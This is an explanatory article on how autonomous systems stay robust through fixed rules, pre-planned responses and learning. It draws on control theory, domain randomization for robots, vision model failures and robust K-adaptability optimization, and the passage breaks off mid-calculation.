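# Invariant, responsive and adaptive strategies for robustness in autonomous systems

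## What do invariant, responsive and adaptive mean?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions while it works, such as a self-driving car or a walking robot. Its designers build and test it under some set of conditions, but conditions change, for example when snow falls, a motor weakens or the owner wants to go somewhere new. The system is robust to the extent that it keeps performing well despite such changes. It can follow one rule that works tolerably in all the conditions, recognise which condition it is in and give a response its designers prepared, or learn from one outing and do better on the next.

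The terms invariant, responsive and adaptive come from *Algorithmic Robustness*, a short white paper by Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues (2023). According to Griffin's *CCC Council Members Publish White Paper on Algorithmic Robustness*, the white paper's four authors sat on the council of the Computing Community Consortium, a US body that promotes computing research, and belonged to its task force on socio-technical resilience. The paper is a roadmap for researchers and policymakers, and it contains no experiments to support two claims it makes about the approaches.

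### System, task and environment

Jensen and colleagues split any application into a system, a task and an environment. For a self-driving car, the system is the control software, the task is to reach the passenger's destination, and the environment is the roads, traffic and weather. A new destination changes the task, while roadworks change the environment. Robustness is how little such changes hurt the car's performance.

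"Performance" also needs to be defined, because it can refer to a car's travel time, fuel use or safety. A car that holds 80 km/h through thick fog has very robust journey times but is very unsafe. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that a statement about robustness is incomplete until it names a target (what should stay stable), a modifier (what changes), a domain (how far the modifier may change) and a tolerance (how much the target may move). *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness assessment under the EU's AI Act, similarly calls for specifying robustness of what and robustness to what. Unlike "this car is robust", the claim "this car's collision rate at most doubles when visibility falls from 500 metres to 50" specifies both and can be checked.

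Jensen and colleagues treat robustness as relative because some loss of performance is unavoidable. Suppose a car's trip takes 30 minutes on a dry day and 45 in snow, while the best possible driver would need 29 and 42. The car's own shortcomings then add one minute in the dry and three in snow. Let J(e) be the system's performance in condition e, scored so that higher is better, and J\*(e) the best performance anyone could achieve there. Robustness depends on the gap J\*(e) − J(e) and how fast it grows as e moves away from familiar conditions. Since J\*(e) is usually unknown, engineers mostly compare one system with another, and call a car more or less robust than some alternative.

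Stability alone isn't enough for robustness, because a system can perform equally badly in all conditions. *Lost in Vagueness* deals with this by assuming that the system performs adequately under standard conditions before anyone assesses its robustness.

### The three definitions

Jensen and colleagues define the three strategies by what happens within and between task instances. A task instance is one run of the task from start to finish, which here is one trip.

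Jensen and colleagues define an invariant system as one that does not respond to changes in task or environment. Their example is a car that drives the same way whatever the lighting, temperature or road conditions. A responsive system acts appropriately for its environment but carries no information from one task instance to another, so it will do the same thing in the same environment again. Their example is a car that slows down when snow, leaves or blowing dust cover the road. An adaptive system carries information over and is itself changed by it. Their example is a car that learns from experience how wind-driven dust affects its braking, and brakes differently on later trips. One system can use all three approaches, each for a different sort of change.

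We can't rank the approaches by these examples, because each one uses a different measure of success. The invariant car keeps its delivery times steady, presumably by taking snowy bends at dry-road speed. The responsive car stays safe, and the adaptive car improves a long-term trade-off between safety and performance.

Jensen and colleagues also restrict themselves to non-adversarial change, meaning change that nobody designed to make the system fail. They include mud on a road sign, for example, but exclude a sticker put there to fool the camera. This restriction helps fixed rules in particular, because an attacker could search for the one condition in which a rule fails.

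They then claim that, all other things being equal, designers should prefer invariant systems, because these need no additional time to adapt, and that systems that are successfully responsive or adaptive can be expected to sustain performance over a wider range of changes. Both claims sound reasonable, but they depend on their qualifiers. Other things are seldom equal, since a driving rule that works on every road may perform worse on each one than a rule made for that road. And if "successfully" just means that the system kept performing under the new conditions, the second claim is nearly true by definition. A better test would compare a fixed rule with a responsive or adaptive one built for the same job, and would include the cases where recognition or learning goes wrong.

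The white paper's two claims concern adaptation time and range of change, which are separate quantities. Adaptation time runs from the change until performance is acceptable again, including the time taken to notice the change, identify it and act on it. The range of change is the set of conditions under which the system still meets a stated level of performance. In *The Elements of Flexibility for Task-Performing Systems*, Mayer, Sotto and Garcke (2022) made a similar distinction when they defined flexibility as the ability to adapt easily from one task to a related one and to cope with a diversity of tasks. A system can do well on adaptation time and poorly on range, or the reverse, so either claim could be false while the other is true.

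### Two meanings of "responsive"

The white paper describes "responsive" in two ways that don't quite match. It defines a responsive system as one that responds appropriately to its environment. In a later passage on combining approaches, a system becomes responsive "by trying each of a set of fixed alternative strategies".

A car that sees snow and slows down has recognised its condition, and it responds almost at once. A car with four traction programmes and no way of telling ice from gravel has to try them in turn. If it needs ten seconds to judge each one, it may spend forty seconds on the search, most of them with the wrong programme running. An invariant system therefore has a large time advantage over a car that searches, but its advantage over a car that recognises its condition may be negligible. Both cars are responsive, because their designers fixed every response beforehand and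 neither car carries anything it has learned into the next trip. The searching car would become adaptive if it remembered on later trips which programme had worked best.

### Classifying the rule and not the action

Taken literally, "unresponsive" would exclude nearly every useful machine. A thermostat's actions vary all day under a fixed rule, which switches the heating on when the room drops below 20 degrees and off when it rises above. In their textbook *Adaptive Control*, Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011) describe this kind of ordinary feedback as a defence against disturbances to the controlled variable, here the room's temperature. It doesn't guard against a change in the process itself. If someone leaves a window open, the house loses heat faster, but the thermostat keeps the settings that suited a closed house.

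From here on, "invariant" describes the rule a system follows. An invariant system applies one mapping from observations to actions and doesn't try to identify what has changed. This definition is broader than Jensen and colleagues' example of a car that drives the same way on every road. It includes a car that steers back whenever it drifts from its lane, even though its steering on ice is very different from its steering on dry asphalt.

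The looser usage has a catch. "If the road is snowy, slow down" is one fixed rule too. Even a system that learns follows some fixed procedure for learning, and *From Model-Based and Adaptive Control to Evolving Fuzzy Control* (2025) points out that adaptive controllers adjust their parameters while their structure stays fixed by design. Something is fixed at every level, so the classification has to rest on what information the action depends on. Write a for the action and π for the rule. Let o be the current observation, c the system's estimate of the present condition, formed during this task instance, and m whatever the system kept from earlier task instances. Then:

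- invariant: a = π(o)
- responsive: a = π(o, c)
- adaptive: a = π(o, c, m), where a system may do without c

The boundary between invariant and responsive strategies is less clear than the one between responsive and adaptive strategies. A neural network that turns camera images into steering commands may infer the road surface in its middle layers even though no designer built that step in, and it can be impossible to tell from outside whether it does. The second boundary is easier to check because one can erase everything the system stored between task instances and see whether its later behaviour changes.

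### Borderline cases

The first hard case is the controller for a four-legged robot in *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021). It estimates a compressed summary of friction, payload and similar conditions from the last half second of the robot's states and actions. Its network weights never change after training, and each observation drops out of its input after half a second, so it is responsive by the definitions above. Yet RMA stands for Rapid Motor Adaptation, because roboticists use "adaptation" for any adjustment of behaviour to suit the conditions, however briefly it lasts.

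Car engineers use "adaptive" the same way. *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (2026) applies the word to a controller that estimates its tyre model from measurements during the drive. In the white paper's sense, such a controller is adaptive only if the estimate is kept for the next trip. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (Ojala, 2026) shows what a saved estimate might look like. After a drive, the method takes the sensor recording, picks out the moments when the tyres slipped enough to reveal the limit of their grip, and fits a curve of friction against distance along the route. So far Ojala has validated it in simulation. A car that loaded this curve before driving the same road again would be adaptive. It would also have information it could hardly get during the trip, because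 a car can generally observe the limit of grip only by getting close to it. If a different car loads the curve, the fleet has adapted even though the second car has learned nothing from its own driving.

A system with fixed weights can still be adaptive. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, meaning one with an internal state that it updates at every step, on sets of related tasks. In one test, the network had several attempts at the same maze. The best strategy is to explore on the first attempt and head straight for the target afterwards, which requires memory, so the internal state carries over between attempts and resets only when the maze changes. The weights stay fixed during these attempts, but the network is adaptive because information from one attempt changes its behaviour on the next.

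To test what the memory holds, Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, trained a second agent whose internal state they wiped after every attempt, but which they told from the second attempt onwards which task it was in. In one test, the agents had ten pulls on two levers, only one of which gave a reward. Both agents guessed on the first pull and chose correctly on the other nine, for an average reward of 9.5. They also matched each other in a corridor with the goal at one end or the other. These are tiny environments with two tasks each, but the result suggests that the first agent's memory stored an estimate of which task it faced, which is close to what the robot dog's controller estimates within a single walk. Here, responsive and adaptive strategies differ in how long the estimate lasts, and an estimate kept from one trip to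 the next can be out of date.

In RL², Duan and colleagues call each attempt an "episode" and a series of attempts a "trial". Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) reverse these terms in *LocoFormer*, whose walking controller keeps its memory after a fall. Memory therefore persists across trials in LocoFormer but is erased at the start of each new trial in RL². In both papers, the task instance is the single attempt.

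The last case can't be classified until a task instance is defined. An autopilot might re-estimate the aircraft's dynamics throughout a ten-hour survey flight and reset on landing. If the whole flight is the task instance, the autopilot is responsive. If each of the forty survey lines is a task instance, it is adaptive from the second line on, even though the aircraft is the same in both cases. Jensen and colleagues give no rule for choosing. The sensible choice is the unit over which performance is scored, fixed before the results come in, because otherwise anyone can get the label they want by dividing the flight differently.

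### The corresponding terms in control engineering

Control engineers have worked with a similar division for decades. Bernhardsson and Åström's lecture slides *Adaptive Control* define robust control as finding a control law that is insensitive to variations in the parameters of the controlled process. Gain scheduling means measuring a variable that correlates well with those variations and changing the controller's settings to match. Adaptive control means designing a controller that can adapt to the variations.

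Robust control corresponds to the invariant strategy. The designer chooses the set of conditions that the controller must tolerate, called the uncertainty set, and looks for one controller that is acceptable across all of them. *Handling Control System Uncertainty* (2026) says that such methods aim to work under the maximum uncertainty without any information about the actual situation.

Gain scheduling corresponds to the responsive strategy. For example, an airliner's autopilot can look up its settings in a stored table according to speed and altitude. Control engineers disagree on whether this is adaptive. Åström's *Adaptive Feedback Control* covers it among the ideas for designing adaptive systems. Landau and colleagues call it "open-loop" adaptive control and say it isn't fully adaptive, because nothing checks whether the new settings improved performance. If the relationship between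 the measurements and the right settings changes, the table is wrong and the system can fail.

Adaptive control fits the white paper's terms least well. For Landau and colleagues, an adaptive controller measures its own performance, compares it with the desired performance and adjusts itself to close the difference. *Concepts, Methods and Techniques in Adaptive Control* reports a shorter test from the control theorist George Zames, in which a non-adaptive controller relies only on information available beforehand, while an adaptive one also uses information that arrives later. Neither definition covers what happens when the run ends. A controller that estimates its process online, computes its settings by a fixed formula and discards the estimates and settings at shutdown is therefore adaptive to a control engineer but responsive in the white paper's terms.

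Landau and colleagues compare the engineering versions in a simulation. Partway through a run, the natural frequency of the controlled process drops from 1 to 0.6 radians per second. An ordinary controller tuned for the original process performs badly after the drop. A robust controller is slightly slower from the start but still performs acceptably afterwards. With adaptation added, the ordinary controller recovers its original performance after a transient, except for a residual oscillation. Filtering removes the oscillation but makes adaptation somewhat slower.

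In that comparison, "robust" names a design method. Gershenson, in *A General Methodology for Designing Self-Organizing Systems*, also uses it for one approach among several, alongside adaptation and anticipation. Jensen and colleagues use it for the goal that the invariant, responsive and adaptive approaches all serve. Because the word has both meanings, an engineer can say without contradiction that adaptive control was more robust than robust control on some job.

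## How can one fixed rule withstand change?

A fixed rule withstands a change if the corrections it already makes are still good enough afterwards. The easiest way to see how much change this allows is to solve a small example by hand.

### A rule with one number in it

Let y(t) be an error at time step t, such as a car's distance from the centre of its lane. The error evolves as

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + u(t) + w(t)

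Here u is the correction the system applies, and w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, that never exceeds 1 in size. The number a determines how much of the current error carries over to the next step. With no correction, the error would halve at a = 0.5 and grow by half at a = 1.5. The designers don't know a, because it depends on things like the car's load and the road surface.

The fixed rule is u(t) = −k·y(t), where the designers choose k once and for all. Putting this into the equation gives

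y(t+1) = (a − k)·y(t) + w(t)

Each step multiplies the old error by a − k and adds a new disturbance. Without disturbances, the error shrinks toward zero only if |a − k| is below 1. A fixed k works for any a between k − 1 and k + 1, an interval of width 2. Increasing k shifts this interval without widening it. If a is 1 and k is 2.5, an error of 1 becomes −1.5 and then 2.25, because every correction overshoots.

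Stability is a low bar, though, because disturbances keep arriving. The latest one adds up to 1 to the error, the one before it up to |a − k|, the one before that up to |a − k|², and so on. If they all happen to add up, the lasting error approaches

1 + |a − k| + |a − k|² + … = 1/(1 − |a − k|)

That is 1 at a perfect match, 2 at a mismatch of 0.5 and 10 at a mismatch of 0.9. Even a designer who knew a exactly couldn't get below 1, since the system can correct a disturbance only after it has happened. The rule exceeds this minimum by 0, 1 and 9 respectively, so the excess is fairly small near the middle of its interval and very large near the edges.

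The example also qualifies the white paper's claim that invariant systems need no time to adapt. The rule does not need time to identify a, but it can still recover slowly. After a single large disturbance, it halves the error in one step when the mismatch is 0.5, but takes seven steps when the mismatch is 0.9.

### Choosing what to protect against

Suppose the designers believe that a lies somewhere in a range A. A cautious choice of k makes the largest possible error as small as it can be:

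minimise over k the maximum, over all a in A, of 1/(1 − |a − k|)

The answer is the midpoint of the range. Robust control applies the same method to much larger problems, with the uncertainty set in place of the range A. Robust optimization does this for decisions in general, from investment to engineering design. It looks for the best decision that satisfies its constraints for every value in the set, as Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis explain in *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010). The designer doesn't have to say how probable each value is, which is useful when the probabilities are unknown.

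A larger set usually costs performance in ordinary conditions. Say that a is normally 1 but rises when the car is heavily loaded. The more load the designers allow for, the further k moves from the value that suits an ordinary day:

| Range of a to cover | Best k | Worst lasting error on an ordinary day (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 1 to 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 to 2.6 | 1.8 | 5 |
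| 1 to 2.9 | 1.95 | 20 |

No single k can cover the range from 1 to 3. The designers could store several values of k and switch between them, but that would make the system responsive.

The loss that robustness causes in ordinary conditions isn't always so large. Bertsimas and colleagues measured it for an investor who wants a good expected return with a low probability of losing money. They had 300 monthly returns for ten assets. An exact method treated those returns as the true distribution, while three robust methods required that the portfolio not lose money for any return in a chosen set. When the future matched the past data, the exact method's loss probability was at most about 2–3% lower than that of the two better robust methods. They then altered every return at random by up to 1%, and the exact method's loss probability rose by as much as 5–6%. With alterations of up to 2%, at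 least one robust method beat it at every level of return. They ran only one random trial, although they describe its results as typical.

The third robust method looked too conservative on the original data, but even altering the data by 5% barely changed its results. It used an uncertainty set with a budget, which lets each asset do badly but limits how badly they can all do together. For a car, such a limit could allow for worn tyres, a heavy load or a weak motor without assuming the unlikely case of all three at their worst at once. Designers still have to choose the size of the budget, and *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) addresses how to derive such a set from past observations. But past observations are a weak guide to conditions that have never occurred, and a worst-case guarantee doesn't cover anything outside the set.

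### Why feedback can't suppress every disturbance

Knowing a exactly wouldn't remove every difficulty, because feedback that suppresses some disturbances makes others worse. Take a = 0.9 and the perfectly matched k = 0.9. A steady push of size 1 would produce a lasting error of 10 without control, and the rule cuts that to 1. If the push reverses direction at every step, however, the uncontrolled error would settle at about 0.53, because successive pushes nearly cancel. The rule raises it to 1, because its correction for the last push acts in the same direction as the next push.

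Control engineers describe this with the sensitivity function S. At each frequency, |S| is the size of a disturbance's effect with feedback divided by its size without feedback. In the example |S| is 0.1 for the steady push and 1.9 for the alternating one, and it passes 1 for disturbances that repeat about every 5.7 steps. Bode's sensitivity integral, named after the engineer Hendrik Bode, states that for a process that is stable on its own

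∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0, taken over all frequencies ω from 0 to π

The integral is negative over frequencies where feedback suppresses errors and positive over those where it amplifies them. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) describes the two areas as exactly balanced and calls this the "waterbed effect", since pushing the curve down in one place raises it in another. A more elaborate linear rule can spread the amplification thinly or move it to other frequencies, but can't remove it. But if |a| is above 1, so that errors grow when left alone, the integral equals π·ln|a| and amplification outweighs suppression.

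A fixed linear rule therefore also depends on a guess about which disturbances will be common. A car tuned to hold its lane in a steady crosswind may do worse on a road with closely spaced bumps, even if its own dynamics haven't changed.

### Training one rule on many simulated worlds

Nobody can solve the worst-case problem by hand for a walking robot with a dozen joints, so engineers usually train a neural network in simulation. Domain randomization varies the simulator throughout training, which makes the learned rule tolerant of change.

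Engineers begin by deciding what to vary. In the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) lists masses, friction, motor strength, delays, sensor noise and outside pushes as common choices. For a robot that uses cameras, engineers also vary the simulated camera images. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compared five such factors for robot arms. Varying the camera position and the table height improved success on real robots more than varying the background, the lighting or the clutter on the table. Varying all five together worked best.

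The next step is to set a range for each parameter. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives ranges for a humanoid 180 cm tall. The narrow setting varied the friction coefficient from 0.8 to 1.2, motor strength by ±10% and communication delay from 0 to 5 milliseconds. The wide setting used 0.4 to 1.6, ±30% and 0 to 15 milliseconds. In both settings, the simulator also pushed the robot in a random direction every four seconds.

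Researchers have no settled method for choosing such numbers. He and Xu's survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) calls the ranges "largely empirical", although some recent systems have a language model propose them. Lee recommends measuring the robot's important properties as accurately as is practical and randomizing only what remains uncertain. For example, He and Xu report that randomization alone wasn't enough for one early four-legged robot, whose rule worked on hardware only after engineers had improved the simulated motors.

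Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026) advises redrawing each parameter's value as often as it changes in reality, so that an object's mass stays fixed during an attempt while sensor noise changes with every reading. Related parameters, such as a material's appearance and friction, should vary together.

Training then proceeds by trial and error. The computer draws a set of parameters ξ, runs the robot in that simulated world, scores the result and adjusts the network's weights θ, over and over. The aim is to

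maximise over θ the average, over random ξ, of J(π_θ; ξ)

where J is the score of rule π_θ in world ξ. This is an average, whereas robust control minimises the worst case, and the two can recommend different rules. In the running example, suppose a is 1 in 95% of simulated runs and 2.2 in the other 5%. Minimising the worst case gives k = 1.6 and a worst lasting error of 2.5 in both conditions. Minimising the average of the two errors gives k of about 1.35, for an error of about 1.5 in the common condition and 6.7 in the rare one. A randomized rule can therefore score well overall and still do badly in a rare condition that was in its training. Some variants train on the worst-scoring worlds, or add an opponent that learns to push the robot off balance. He and Xu judge that this caution helps when the target is unknown and failure is expensive, and wastes performance otherwise.

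Engineers can let the ranges widen during training instead of fixing them in advance. In automatic domain randomization, training starts with little variation, and each range widens once the rule meets a performance threshold within the current range, so the network trains on easy worlds before hard ones. OpenAI used this method in 2019 to train a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube, with a conventional program choosing the moves. According to *Physical AI*, the hand succeeded in six of ten attempts on cubes that needed 15 face rotations and in two of ten on the hardest cubes, which needed 26. The project also relied on a cube fitted with sensors and on months of large-scale training. With automatic widening, engineers don't have to guess how fast to expand the ranges, but they still choose which parameters have ranges.

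### Why wide ranges make a robot cautious

Suppose a robot's sensors give the same readings on ice and on dry concrete until its foot slips. A rule that acts only on the current reading must take the same step on both surfaces. If training included a lot of ice, the best single step is probably short and slow, and the robot will take it on concrete too. Lee describes this effect as a policy behaving conservatively even on the nominal robot, the one whose properties match the designers' best estimate. It is the same compromise as moving k away from the value that suits an ordinary day. Training ranges can also be too narrow. Cha and colleagues got their most accurate forward walking speed from ranges between their narrow and wide settings.

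Even modest variation during training can help considerably. *GzDRL* (2026) trained two rules for simulated quadrotor drones balancing a pole, one with fixed physical parameters and the other with mass, inertia and motor response times varied by up to 10%. Across 1,000 test flights with varied parameters, the rule trained with variation averaged a reward of 643, compared with 440 for the other. It had scored slightly lower during training, 398 against 428, but this is poor evidence that variation reduces performance, because the scores varied widely and the two rules trained under different conditions.

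Wider ranges don't help if the simulator lacks the effect that causes trouble. Cha and colleagues show that changing a simulator's parameters is equivalent to adding extra torques at the robot's joints, and that the simulator's equations limit which patterns of torque can occur. If those equations leave out some kind of friction in the gears, changing the other parameters may not reproduce it. Cha and colleagues instead generated the torques with small neural networks whose weights they redrew at random for every simulated attempt. They then tested the real humanoid, with modified feet and extra batteries, on a soft gym mat. The robot collapsed when using the rules from all three training runs with ordinary domain randomization, but walked steadily when using those trained with the random torques. This was one robot in one unfamiliar setting, but the result suggests that the kinds of variation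 in an uncertainty set can matter as much as its size.

Training with domain randomization does not necessarily produce an invariant rule. Lee notes that a network with memory can infer a hidden quantity, such as a slowly changing payload, from a sequence of observations. The humanoid's controller has such a memory, so it may succeed partly by inferring its condition. That would make it responsive, like the robot dog's controller in RMA.

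### Learning what to ignore

Varying the lighting and textures in training images teaches a network that these don't affect the right answer. A car's camera system should find the same stop sign at noon and at dusk, and a network that does so has learned an invariance. He and Xu credit a 2017 experiment with introducing this use of randomization. Its network, trained only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera angles, located real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

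A network can also learn to ignore a difference that matters. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, using a reversible image classifier. For each picture, the network computed scores for 1,000 categories, plus many other numbers that played no part in the classification. The researchers combined the scores from one picture with the unused numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. They could use this method to make an image of almost anything receive any classification they chose.

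The classifier was about as accurate as standard ones of its time, and a similar attack worked on a conventional network, so the unusual design wasn't the cause. Jacobsen and colleagues attributed much of the problem to the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label. Once a few features provide that evidence, the objective doesn't push the network to use the rest. They proposed an objective that penalises leaving useful evidence in the unused numbers.

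Engineers often defend classifiers by training them to keep the same answer when an attacker changes an image slightly. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that classifiers trained this way were more likely to miss small changes that altered the correct answer. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) later reported relatively high robustness both to these changes and to changes that should not affect the answer, when training included examples of both at the same time. It also found that the earlier method of generating the altered images had mislabelled some of them, and used human judgements instead.

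All these images came from deliberate attacks, which the white paper would exclude because it covers only non-adversarial change. But more recent models make the same error after simple edits. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a small model that answers questions about pictures on pairs of images, one normal and one edited to change a count, such as the number of legs on an animal. The model counted correctly in 138 of the normal images but in only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138 images, it gave the same answer after the edit.

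Larger models have made the same mistake. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) counted correctly in 15.1% of edited images and gave the familiar but wrong count in 84.5%. But it was right about 85.1% of edited industrial images, so the failure depends heavily on the subject. Perhaps a model is more strongly biased toward the usual number of legs on a dog than toward the usual state of a machine part.

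A fixed rule can be so stable that a robot carries on with its old task when the task changes. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce arm movements. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) changed the instruction to name a different fruit on the table, such as the peach instead of the pear. The arm reached for the original fruit in all ten attempts. Another model, tested in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), made nearly the same movements when the instruction was replaced with random letters, and it grasped at empty air when the object was missing.

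Such models still respond to some language. Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found that two recent models reacted little when instructions were rephrased or named objects that weren't there, but strongly to directional words and to an empty instruction. A designer would want a model to be insensitive to rephrasing but not to a missing object, and a test that only reworded instructions wouldn't reveal the second problem.

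The problem remains open in late 2026. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) examined six vision-language-action models and identified two shortcuts. In one, the arm goes to the same place in a familiar scene even when the instruction names a different object. In the other, it goes to where the requested object stood during training, even if the object has since moved. A model's internal activity can still indicate the right object while the arm reaches for the wrong one, so better vision alone may not solve the problem. The paper's correction, which needs no retraining, raised the share of attempts in which the arm reached the target from 22.0% to 52.6% on one benchmark with moved objects.

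## How does a system choose among responses fixed in advance?

In the running example, a system that stores several values of k and picks one to suit the present condition can cover a wider range of a than it could with a single value. Suppose a can be anywhere from 0 to 4, and the designers want the worst lasting error, 1/(1 − |a − k|), to be 2 or less. The mismatch |a − k| must then be at most 0.5. Each value of k covers an interval of width 1, so the designers need four values, at k = 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5.

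With K evenly spaced controllers, the largest mismatch is 2/K and the worst lasting error is K/(K − 2):

| Number of controllers | Worst lasting error for a between 0 and 4 |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | no limit |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 1.11 |

Each extra controller helps less than the one before, because even a perfect match leaves an error of 1. The table also assumes that the system always uses the right controller, but choosing it is the hard part.

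### Measuring, predicting and trying

The simplest method is gain scheduling, which uses a measured condition to look up the response, as an autopilot does with speed and altitude. If *a* depended mainly on the car's load, a sensor in the suspension could measure the load and a table could supply *k*. Selection would take only as long as reading the sensor.

The measurement has to be accurate, though. If it can be off by 0.1, a car whose true a is 1.09 might be measured at 0.99 and load k = 0.5, which gives a lasting error of about 2.4. To keep the error at 2, neighbouring controllers have to overlap, and the designers need five of them instead of four. They need seven if the measurement can be off by 0.25, and no finite number is enough if it can be off by 0.5.

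Multiple-model switching doesn't need a sensor for the condition. The designers pair each controller with a model of the process, here one that assumes a is 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5. At every step, each model predicts the next error from the current error and the correction. The system compares the predictions with what happened and uses the controller whose model has recently been most accurate. A model that assumes the value aᵢ misses by

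(a − aᵢ)·y(t) + w(t)

Say the true a is 3.1, the system starts with k = 0.5, and there are no disturbances. An error of 1 grows to 2.6 in one step. The four models miss by 2.6, 1.6, 0.6 and 0.4, so the system switches to k = 3.5, and the error shrinks from then on.

With disturbances of up to 1, a single step may not be enough to separate the two best models, and separating them is harder when the error is small. If y is 0.1, the four models' predictions differ by at most 0.3, and a disturbance can easily hide the difference. A wrong controller can therefore stay in use until the error grows enough to make the evidence against it clear.

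Some designs blend several controllers, giving more weight to those whose models fit better. Others start from the best stored model and then tune its parameters, which is slower but more accurate.

A system with neither a suitable sensor nor a set of models can try its responses in turn and keep the one that scores best. In the same example, suppose it tries each controller for three steps, starting with k = 0.5. That controller multiplies the error by 2.6 at every step and the next one, k = 1.5, multiplies it by 1.6, so the error reaches 72 times its original size before the third controller begins to reduce it. A system that started from the other end of the list would have found the right controller immediately. Trying responses in turn therefore suits tasks in which a few bad attempts do little harm.

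### Choosing K plans in advance

The running example has one uncertain number, and spacing the controllers evenly is obviously best. Most problems aren't like this. Operations researchers study the general version under the name K-adaptability, which Bertsimas and Caramanis introduced in 2010. A planner makes some decision x now, such as where to put depots, and also fixes K plans p₁ to p_K. The condition ξ then becomes known, and the planner uses whichever plan is best for it. If f is the cost and Ξ the uncertainty set, the problem is to

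minimise over x and p₁, …, p_K the maximum, over all ξ in Ξ, of the minimum, over i from 1 to K, of f(x, pᵢ, ξ)

The inner minimum is the choice among stored plans, the maximum is the worst condition that could occur, and the outer minimum is the designer's choice, made beforehand, of which plans to store. With K = 1, this is the robust optimization of the previous section. With unlimited K, every condition can have its own best response, and the problem becomes two-stage robust optimization.

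Planners often want K to be small for practical reasons. *Bounding the Optimal Number of Policies for Robust K-Adaptability* (Kurtz, 2024) gives the examples of radiotherapy and disaster management, where a doctor or planner has to approve each plan. *A K-adaptability Approach to Proton Radiation Therapy Robust Treatment Planning* (2025) applies the method to radiotherapy.

A few plans can capture most of the benefit of having many. Subramanyam, Gounaris and Wiesemann (2018), in *K-Adaptability in Two-Stage Mixed-Integer Robust Optimization*, tested this on random road networks with 20 to 50 junctions. Any road could take up to 50% longer than normal, but the total slowdown was limited to the equivalent of three roads at their worst. The planner chose K routes before knowing which roads were slow, then took the fastest of them once the delays were known. In the worst case, two routes were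 about 8.3% better than one, while ten were only about 0.1% better than eight. Subramanyam and colleagues suggest that the larger sets were close to the best that any number of routes could achieve.

The benefit depends on the problem, however. In another of their tests, a company chose which projects to invest in, either before or after learning about the risks, and could take out loans. Using four plans instead of one raised the worst-case profit by as much as 115%.

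Subramanyam and colleagues also list conditions under which a limited K loses nothing. The obvious one is that only finitely many responses exist and the planner stores them all. A more useful case is when the uncertainty affects only costs, not which plans are possible, and the uncertainty set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two possible conditions is also possible. K then only needs to exceed the number of uncertain quantities or the number of decisions in a plan, whichever is smaller. If the plans can also be mixed freely, one stored plan is enough. For example, a company that can split its deliveries between two roads in any proportion can find one fixed split that does as well in the worst case as choosing the split after conditions are known.

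Kurtz extended the second condition to many nonlinear costs, for which it is enough to have one more plan than there are uncertain quantities. When the uncertainty affects which plans are possible, his guarantees can require exponentially many plans.

Sometimes no finite number of stored responses is enough. *Finite Adaptability in Two-Stage Robust Optimization* (Kedad-Sidhoum, Medvedev and Meunier, 2023) gives a problem in which the response has to equal an uncertain quantity that can take any value between 0 and 1, so a thousand stored responses cover only a thousand of the possible values. In a second problem, the lowest achievable objective value is 0, but no finite set of plans brings it below 2. These examples disprove a claim by Bertsimas and Caramanis about when the loss disappears as K grows, and the paper proves a corrected version with a stricter condition.

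Finding the plans can also take a lot of computation. In the road networks with 20 junctions, Subramanyam and colleagues' program found provably optimal pairs of routes in 99 of 100 cases within two hours. With 50 junctions and four routes, it did so in none of the 100 cases, although it found good routes within a minute.

Poss, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) proved in *The complexity landscape of robust (integer) linear programming* that finding K plans never gets easier as K rises, at least while K stays moderate relative to the size of the problem. When plans consist of whole-number decisions, the K-plan problem is at least as hard as the one-plan problem and no harder than the two-stage problem. Surprisingly, though, finding K plans is no harder than finding one if all the quantities are whole numbers and the planner's first decision affects which conditions can occur.

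Limiting the number of plans can make the designer's job harder. Kedad-Sidhoum and colleagues point out that, for one class of problems, computing a best plan for each condition is easier than computing the best two plans to store. But once K plans are stored, choosing the best one for a known condition only requires comparing K objective values.

### How many responses are worth storing?

An extra plan can't make the choice worse if the condition is known, but a larger repertoire also means a longer search if the system has to try its plans to find the best one. This tradeoff is easy to calculate in one of Kurtz's examples, restated here in terms of roads. A storm causes one hour of delay in total, spread over many roads in unknown proportions, and each plan is to use one road. With K roads to choose from, the worst storm spreads its delay evenly over those K, so the driver loses 1/K of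 an hour on any of them.

Now suppose that checking a road costs c hours and that the driver checks all K. The worst total loss is

1/K + cK

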